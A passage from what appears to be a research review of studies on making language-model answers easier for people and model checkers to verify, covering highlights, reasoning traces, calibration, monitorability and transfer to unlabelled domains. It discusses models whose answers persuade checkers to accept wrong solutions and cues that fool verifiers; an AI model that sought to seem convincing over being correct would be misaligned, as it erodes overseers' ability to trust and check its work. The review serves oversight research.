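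Si and colleagues also report that average confidence was above 0.6 even when people were wrong, and call this overconfidence. That conclusion depends on how they converted a five-point confidence scale into numbers. They scored the lowest rating as 0, but someone who has no idea whether a claim is true still has a 50% chance of judging it correctly. A score of 0.6 is therefore not a 60% probability of being correct, and subtracting accuracy from it doesn't give the true gap between confidence and accuracy.

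### Highlights, reasoning traces and formats

A change of style can alter verdicts even when the words stay the same. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to mark the facts in their solutions that came from the question, so that these could be shown in colour. They gave 63 students ten solutions each, with up to two minutes per solution. Some students saw only highlighted solutions, and the others saw the same text without highlights. Half of the solutions in the pool were wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates.

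| | Time | Right solutions accepted (H) | Wrong solutions accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 47 s | 84.5% | 45.2% | 1.14 | −0.45 |
| No highlights | 62 s | 78.8% | 27.8% | 1.39 | −0.11 |

Highlights made students faster, more willing to accept solutions, and probably somewhat worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. The increase in F is firmer than the increase in H, which could easily be chance given about 30 students per group and large differences between students. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. On these figures, that would be true if more than about 75% of the solutions were right. The researchers didn't collect confidence ratings, so students may also have become surer of wrong solutions they would have accepted anyway.

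The reasoning that a model writes before answering could affect trust in the same way. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose these problems because the participants, who were high-school graduates, would rarely be able to solve them. The participants, in five groups of 25, judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1 and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

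| What participants saw | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, and d′ was slightly higher for traces than for two-sided arguments. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether they are right or wrong, and that only two-sided arguments improve discrimination. Each rate comes from about 100 judgements, too few to show whether traces or two-sided arguments are better. Persuasion can also raise H and barely affect F if most errors are either obvious or invisible, as an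 earlier section explained.

Better evidence that traces can mislead comes from participants' ratings of whether an explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| Participant's view of the trace | Share of answers judged right | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 86.7% | 55.8% |
| Not helpful | 35.6% | 66.7% |

People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer and did only slightly better than chance. But they rated the traces after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided the answer was right.

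People also don't always perform best with the format they think supports them best. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5 solutions in six formats. Some of the solutions contained one planted error. Afterwards, participants chose the format that gave them the most confidence in their decisions. The table covers the two most popular choices and plain step-by-step reasoning.

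| Format | Chosen for decision confidence | Correct solutions wrongly flagged | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 16 of 50 | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of subproblems | 15 of 50 | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Plain steps | 4 of 50 | 7.7% | 95.5% |

Lim and colleagues emphasise the second column of figures, which they call false alarms. These are rejections of right answers, so they lower H. The percentages are consistent with 2 flags on 26 plain solutions and 5 on 24 solutions with subproblems, a difference of three judgements. The gap in locating errors between plain steps and the plan format is larger and more convincing. When participants rated how far they would rely on each solution as they read it, plain steps ranked first. Asking about each solution may therefore measure its quality better than asking about formats at the end of the session.

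Two other studies from 2026 also separate trust from accuracy. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that the response people chose as more trustworthy was not always the better one, and that sources raised trust on factual and technical questions but had little effect on subjective ones. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures users' perceptions separately from their accuracy. It also measures how often a user's feedback leads the model to correct a wrong answer. A legibility study could use the same test, since a checker who has really found an error should be able to point it out.

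### Confidence scores from model checkers

With a model checker, the experimenter can read p directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words. Steyvers and colleagues did this for short answers by asking the model whether its proposed answer was true or false and taking the probability of "true". They note that asking a model to state its confidence in words has proved less accurate.

These raw scores are often badly calibrated. The models Steyvers and colleagues tested were overconfident on multiple-choice questions and somewhat underconfident on short answers. The verifier built by Kirchner and colleagues learned only to score right solutions above wrong ones, so there is no reason to expect 80% of the solutions it scores at 0.8 to be right. An experimenter can still use such scores to rank answers, but calibration errors and Brier scores mean little unless the raw scores are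 first converted into probabilities.

A common conversion uses a set of answers whose correctness is known and fits the curve

log-odds that the answer is right = a + b × log-odds of the raw score.

If b is positive, the conversion preserves the ranking, so the area under the ROC curve doesn't change. The fitted curve depends on the share of correct answers, so the experimenter should keep that share the same in the fitting and test sets.

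The result can depend on which answers the experimenter uses to fit the curve. If the experimenter fits one curve to the control's answers and another to the trained model's, the second curve will correct for any general increase in the scores. In the worked example, this would erase the difference between the situation before training and the persuasive change, just as subtracting the excess did. To detect overconfidence, the experimenter should fit the curve to the control's answers and apply it unchanged to the trained model's. A separate curve for the trained model is still useful as a further analysis, because it shows how much information the scores contain once the overconfidence is removed.

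Money and reading time don't affect model checkers, but instructions do. A checker told to be strict may give lower scores to everything, so its instructions have to stay the same for both models. Recalibrated scores also describe only that checker, so a small model's well-calibrated confidence doesn't show whether people reading the same answers would be overconfident.

### When higher confidence is warranted

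Checkers should become more confident if answers become easier to verify, and accept-or-reject verdicts can miss this benefit. Suppose checkers are correct 90% of the time but only 70% sure, because they can't follow every step. If clearer steps leave accuracy at 90% and raise confidence to 90%, confidence minus accuracy goes from −20 points to zero, and checkers can stop rechecking answers they already judged correctly.

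Greater confidence can also be warranted because the model is usually right. The Brier scores in the worked example assumed that half the answers were right, as they would be in a balanced experiment. With the same stated probabilities, the scores change if 80% of answers are right:

| | Brier score if 50% are right | Brier score if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.133 | 0.091 |
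| After a persuasive change | 0.175 | 0.079 |
| After a real gain in checkability | 0.043 | 0.031 |

When 80% of the answers are right, the persuasive change improves the score. Checkers were too suspicious before, with an average p of 0.69, and the change raises it to 0.82. The change breaks even when about 74% of the answers are right. So checkers who look overconfident in a balanced experiment may be well calibrated in ordinary use, and the experimenter should calculate the scores for the share of right answers that users will see.

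But warranted confidence isn't necessarily evidence of checkability. After the persuasive change, checkers are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Simply telling them how often the model is right might have raised their confidence by a similar amount. They are also more confident in every wrong answer, which matters most where accepting a single error does serious harm. A better Brier score together with greater separation on the same problems would be evidence of checkability.

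A study that includes only correct answers can't show whether checkers have become more accurate or just more confident. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which citations tended to make correct claims about data seem more accurate. That effect is desirable, but a citation that only looked impressive could produce it too. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which four of the ten statements contained errors.

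Readers' confidence can become better founded even when they check nothing. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that wrote "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" according to the model's internal probability. To do this, they kept only the estimates from their second experiment in which the wording happened to match that probability. People's calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not.

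A legibility-trained model could achieve the same improvement by sounding hesitant when it is likely to be wrong. Checkers would then be relying on a cue rather than verifying the answer, as they would if numbered steps appeared mainly in correct solutions. To test for this, the experimenter can remove expressions of certainty or doubt from every answer and measure the separation again.

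## Testing transfer to domains without labels

Every measure of checking described so far, from the false-alarm rate to the Brier score, compares checkers' verdicts with correct answers, which nobody has in an unlabelled domain. Suppose a model that learned to write legibly about school arithmetic now writes research proofs, and readers accept 80% of them instead of 60%. We can't tell from the acceptance rate whether readers are recognising more sound proofs or believing more faulty ones.

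A style learned in training may transfer to a new domain even if checkability doesn't. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on factual answers that averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. When a prompt then asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, a fine-tuned model wrote one sentence and ignored the lowercase requirement. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) warns that an automatic judge can rate an answer as helpful even when its style doesn't suit the subject, such as an answer about cooking written in the style of an engineering forum.

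Something that only correlates with correctness can transfer to a new domain in place of correctness itself. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) looked for patterns in models' internal activity that separate right answers from wrong ones, then tested whether patterns found in maths problems also worked on questions about films, and the reverse. The part that tracked the model's own judgement of an answer kept its meaning in all eight tests, while the part tied to actual correctness often reversed. No one read or checked answers in that experiment, but legibility training could fail in a similar way if the model learns what a convincing solution looks like.

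No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether legibility training transfers between domains, as Kirchner and colleagues hope, by training a model in one domain and measuring how well checkers judge its answers in another.

### Substitutes for the missing answers

The simplest substitute for an unlabeled domain is a labeled one that the experimenter keeps out of training. The experimenter must also avoid using its labels to choose a prompt, a verifier or a stopping point. A gain then shows that checkability transferred to that domain.

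The result may still be too optimistic for truly unlabelled domains. Labels are easy to get when a program can confirm the answer, and such tasks often break into steps that a reader can confirm too. Research proofs and legal opinions lack labels partly because they are hard to check. An experimenter can look for this problem by testing several domains at increasing distances from the training tasks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) uses the standard terms "near" and "far" transfer for this distance. If the training tasks were school arithmetic, competition maths would be near transfer and contract law would be far transfer. If the benefit shrinks steadily with distance, there is little reason to expect it in research proofs.

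Slow expert review can supply labels in the target domain itself. Robotics researchers rely on it because, for many physical tasks, no program can fully define success. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and concludes that human verdicts come closest to the intended task but are costly and can be subjective or inconsistent.

Random mistakes by experts make a real gain look smaller. Balanced accuracy depends on the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, H − F. If a tenth of the labels in each group are wrong at random, the measured difference between H and F is

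(0.9H + 0.1F) − (0.9F + 0.1H) = 0.8(H − F).

A true gain of 8 points in balanced accuracy would then appear as 6.4.

Mistakes that experts share with the checkers are more dangerous. If both accept a persuasive but wrong proof, the study counts the checker as correct, and the more persuasive model gets a better score. Experts should therefore solve the problem before reading any model's answer, or judge answers in a common format without knowing which model wrote them.

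For some tasks, later events provide the label. A repaired program keeps working or crashes, and a forecast comes true or doesn't. These outcomes show whether checkers can identify conclusions that turn out to be right, but they are a noisy measure of the reasoning, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. Outcomes can also be systematically missing. If a company tries only the repairs that its checkers accept, it never learns how many of the rejected ones would have worked, so it can't calculate H unless it also tries a random sample of them.

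Experimenters can use planted errors to test checkability without labels for the original answers. They insert a known mistake in a copy of each answer and measure how much less often checkers accept the copy than the original. Any unknown errors are in both versions, so the difference comes from the planted one. Checkers should also mark the faulty line, because rejecting a copy for some other reason doesn't show that they found the planted mistake.

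A large drop in acceptance when errors are planted shows that checkers can find errors of that kind, but they may still miss the model's own. Roytburg and colleagues had weak models check reasoning traces on competition maths, some with a planted wrong result and some with natural errors. They used F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if the checker flags most of the wrong traces and few of the right ones. For traces from DeepSeek-R1, F1 was 0.901 with planted errors and 0.846 with natural ones. For traces from GPT-OSS-120B, it fell from 0.832 to 0.470. The natural errors came from problems that most of the models had failed, so difficulty may explain part of the fall. Still, testing only planted errors would have hidden most of the difference in F1 between these two models.

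In open-ended tasks, people may disagree about what "correct" means. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people reviewing the work of a computer-use agent, and finds that their criteria for a correct result were subjective and changed. If five experts split three to two over a legal argument, no verdict will match all of their opinions. An experimenter can define the target as the verdict that most experts reach after long review, then measure whether hurried checkers come closer to it. The result shows agreement with considered opinion, which is often what users want, though the experts may all be wrong. Planted errors help here too, because a false quotation is false regardless of which experts are right about the argument. But a reader could catch every false quotation and still be unable to judge the argument as a whole.

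### Net transfer

Once a domain has labels or a substitute, the experimenter can remove the part of the gain that style alone would produce. For domain d, let S be checkers' balanced accuracy on the starting model's answers, L their accuracy on the legibility-trained model's, and B their accuracy on the style-only baseline's. Then

net gain in d = (L − S) − (B − S) = L − B.

Net transfer is this net gain in a domain that the legibility training didn't include. An invented example shows how much difference the subtraction can make:

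| | Mathematics (used in training) | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from legibility training | 15 points | 8 points |
| Gain from the style-only baseline | 6 points | 7 points |
| Net gain | 9 points | 1 point |

Without the baseline, 8 points of the 15-point gain in mathematics, more than half, seem to have transferred. Subtracting the baseline leaves 1 point, about a ninth of the net gain in mathematics. Checkers may still benefit from the other 7 points, but the change in style alone could have produced them.

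The study needs the starting model's score, although it cancels out of the net gain. If the style-only baseline makes answers 7 points harder to judge and legibility training changes nothing, the net gain is 7 points even though checkers do no better than they did with the starting model.

The experimenter must also confirm that the baseline keeps its style in the new domain. A baseline that numbers its lines on arithmetic problems might return to long paragraphs on contracts, while the legibility-trained model keeps numbering. An experimenter who subtracts the baseline's score would then mistake the benefit of numbering for transferred checkability.

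### The nearest existing experiments

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, come closest to a direct test, although they rewrote answers instead of training a model to write better ones. Three small models from different companies judged each answer with its justification. The judgments fall into four groups: those of right answers and those of wrong answers, each split by whether the judge had been correct without seeing a justification. The score is the judges' average accuracy across the four groups, weighted equally, and random guessing would score 50 out of 100.

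Their main method for mathematics compares a solution with several alternative solutions to the same problem, then rewrites it to flag any disagreements. They also tried purely stylistic rewrites, including one that arranges the justification in numbered steps. The table shows the changes in score, averaged over the three models whose answers they rewrote, and the last row is the first row minus the second.

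| Change in score (points) | Competition maths (MATH-500) | School maths (GSM8K) | Academic questions (MMLU) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging disagreements | +4.2 | +5.3 | +1.4 | −3.0 |
| Numbered steps only | +1.1 | −3.1 | +1.7 | +0.7 |
| Net gain | +3.1 | +8.4 | −0.3 | −3.7 |

The net gain is positive on both sets of maths problems but disappears or reverses on both sets of factual questions. The pattern is the same with either of the other two stylistic rewrites as the baseline. On academic questions, flagging disagreements seemed to help by 1.4 points, but so did numbering the steps. On school maths, the net gain exceeds the actual gain because numbering the steps made the answers harder to judge.

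These figures come from only 200 questions per dataset, and the stylistic rewrites don't imitate the expressions of doubt that the main method adds. Zhu and colleagues compared their model judges with people only on competition maths, so we don't know whether people would show the same pattern on factual questions.

A legibility study could copy the design of *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026), which trained models separately on maths, code, science and instruction-following, then tested each one in several domains with the same monitoring model. The paper measured monitorability, which is how well a model's reasoning trace reveals what influenced its answer, such as a hint in the prompt. Monitorability differs from checkability because a trace can show that the model followed a hint and still be hard to verify.

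Gains in monitorability didn't transfer consistently. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its monitorability slightly in science and considerably in code. Training on instruction-following, or on all four kinds of task together, usually gave the best results. This fits Kirchner and colleagues' hope that diverse training helps, but it also suggests that training on a single domain could produce misleadingly good or bad results.

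Other researchers report that problem-solving ability transfers, which is a separate claim from saying that checkability does. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), Zhang trained a model on its own solutions to school maths problems, keeping a solution only if the final answer was correct and a program found no serious fault in its arithmetic or consistency. After five rounds, accuracy on competition maths had risen from 45.5% to 51.2%, compared with 46.2% when he kept every solution with a correct answer. Nobody tested whether readers got better at judging the model's solutions. Its correct solutions to school problems passed the program's checks more often, as one would expect after training on solutions that passed them.

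*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) used a reward closer to legibility. The model earned extra reward when a smaller model could take over its partly written solution and reach the right answer. After training on competition maths, it solved 92.0% of school maths problems, compared with 89.4% after training with rewards for correct answers and format alone. But a smaller model that can continue a correct solution might still accept a wrong one.

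A model can get much better at solving problems without its answers becoming easier to check. Zhu and colleagues followed the open model Tulu3.1-8B from its first version to its final release. Its accuracy on school maths rose by as much as 56 points, while their measure of how well judges could assess its answers changed little.

### A complete study

A direct test needs a starting model and four models built from it: a correctness-only model, the legibility-trained model, a style-only baseline and a persuasion-only control. All training is in mathematics. The second domain could be questions about whether a person qualifies for a benefit under written rules. The experimenters know the answers because the rules determine them, but checking an answer means comparing each step with the rules instead of recomputing a number.

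1. Finish training all five models before running any of them on the benefit questions.
2. Confirm that the baseline matches the legibility-trained model's style in both domains, and that people accept more wrong answers from the persuasion-only control than from the starting model.
3. Select answers to the same problems from every model, half right and half wrong, with errors of similar difficulty.
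4. Recruit different checkers for each domain, none of whom have seen answers in the trained style.
5. Show every checker answers from all five models in random order, with authorship hidden and the same time limit.
6. Ask for the probability that each answer is right, a verdict, and the location of any error.

Using new checkers in the second domain matters because people who judged the maths answers may have learned to trust numbered lines. Every checker sees answers from all five models, so the legible answers may teach checkers what to look for. That would raise their accuracy on the other models' answers and shrink the differences between models. The experimenter can detect this by having some additional checkers judge only one model.

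The experimenters should set the decision rules before seeing any results. For example, they could conclude that transfer has occurred if the 95% confidence interval for the net gain on benefit questions is entirely above zero and checkers accept no more wrong answers than they did from the starting model. They could rule out useful transfer if the interval is entirely below 5 points. An interval from 1 to 4 points would then mean a real but small effect, and one from −2 to 9 would be inconclusive.

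The table lists the main patterns that could appear. "Better" means that checkers separate right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

| Result in mathematics | Result in the new domain | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility-trained better than style-only | Legibility-trained better than style-only, and fewer wrong answers accepted | Checkability transferred to this domain |
| Legibility-trained better than style-only | Both equally better than the starting model | The benefit of the style transferred, but nothing beyond it |
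| Legibility-trained better than style-only | Neither better than the starting model | No transfer, or checkers who can't use the answers |
| Both equally better than the starting model | Both equally better than the starting model | The style explains the gain in both domains |
| Legibility-trained better than style-only | Wrong answers accepted as often as the persuasion-only control's | Persuasive content transferred |
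| Legibility-trained better than style-only | Legibility-trained and correctness-only equally better than style-only | Training for correctness may explain the gain |

### How many judgements the study needs

Suppose checkers are 70% accurate on the style-only baseline's answers and 75% accurate on the legibility-trained model's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements needed for each model is

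n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25] / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the standard bell curve and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance.

Testing whether the net gain is smaller in the new domain than in mathematics takes more data, because the comparison combines four uncertain figures instead of two. Detecting a 5-point difference between the two net gains would take about 2,500 judgements per model in each domain. A study of five models in two domains would therefore need about 25,000 judgements, compared with the 15,983 that Kirchner and colleagues collected.

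At that sample size, if checkers scored 78% and 77%, the 95% confidence interval for the hypothetical 1-point net gain would run from about −1.3 to 3.3 points. This would rule out a 5-point benefit but leave open whether anything transferred. Detecting a true difference of 1 point would take about 27,000 judgements per model.

These calculations assume that every judgement is independent, but judgements by the same person or about the same answer tend to agree. If each group contains m judgements and any two in a group have correlation ρ, the required number grows by a factor of about

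1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose 25 checkers judge each answer and the correlation between judgements of the same answer is 0.2. The factor is then 5.8, so the study needs 7,250 judgements instead of 1,250. Collecting more answers, with fewer judgements of each, is usually a better use of money. Differences between checkers matter less if each checker judges all five models, because a careless checker then lowers every model's score.

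### When the checker fails instead of the answer

If checkers do no better in the new domain, the answers may lack checkable steps, or the checkers may not know enough to check the steps that are there. Zhang and colleagues point out that a check can be informative in principle and still be too hard for a person to carry out. For example, the claim "this compound dissolves in ethanol" is precise, but a reader who knows no chemistry can't test it without looking it up.

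Roytburg and colleagues found signs of this problem when weak models checked graduate-level science answers. In tests with planted errors on competition maths, their measure of how much a trace helps weaker models had a correlation of 0.90 with how often a flagged trace really was wrong. On the science questions, the correlation was 0.77 but fell to −0.09 after they adjusted for length. They attribute this to the weak models' lack of scientific knowledge, because a trace can't prove the facts it relies on.

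For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues tested having a strong model check each claim in a justification and mark the doubtful ones. On average, this raised the judges' score by 6.6 points on academic questions and 4.4 on common misconceptions. Flagging disagreements between solutions had done little on these questions or made things worse. So the judges could use better information when they had it.

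Two further tests can show where a legibility study failed. In the first, the same checkers judge answers that experts wrote to be as checkable as possible, some with planted mistakes. If the checkers miss those mistakes too, the trained model's writing is probably not the main problem. In the second, checkers with more knowledge, more time or a reference book judge the original answers. If they do better on the legibility-trained model's answers than on the style-only baseline's, the training added checkable content that the first group couldn't use. If they do equally well on both, the training probably added none.

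A stronger checker isn't always more useful. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that checkers much stronger than the model under test detected errors better on trivia questions. On academic multiple-choice questions, the size of the gap made no clear difference, and checkers of the same size from a different model family did best. Model checkers also make different mistakes. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Researchers who rely on one model checker may therefore mistake its weakness for a failure to transfer.

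The checker from the training loop is an especially poor choice. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, trained verifiers to judge whether a model-written SQL database query correctly answered a user's question, using 6,400 labelled examples from eight databases. To test transfer, he trained on seven databases and tested on the eighth, repeating this for each database. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

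| Verifier | Familiar databases | Unseen databases |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 0.768 | 0.661 |
| ModernBERT | 0.785 | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.766 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.798 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o, without this training | not given | 0.710 |

The trained verifiers lost much of their skill on unseen databases, even though the task stayed the same. A larger model, more varied databases and explanations from a stronger judge didn't close the gap. Richardson suggests that the verifiers had learned surface features of particular databases instead of a general way to reason about queries.

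Part of the drop may come from how he calculated the scores. For unseen databases, he scored each database separately and averaged the results. GPT-4o scores 0.710 by that method but 0.770 when all the questions are pooled, because pooling also gives credit for recognising which databases are easier. If the figures for familiar databases are pooled, the true loss is smaller than the table shows. This problem doesn't affect the comparison with GPT-4o on unseen databases, where GPT-4o did better on every database.

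The verifier in legibility training is a small model trained on one labelled domain. If it gives low scores to answers in a new domain, the experimenter can't tell whether the prover's answers are less checkable there or the verifier is worse at recognising good ones.
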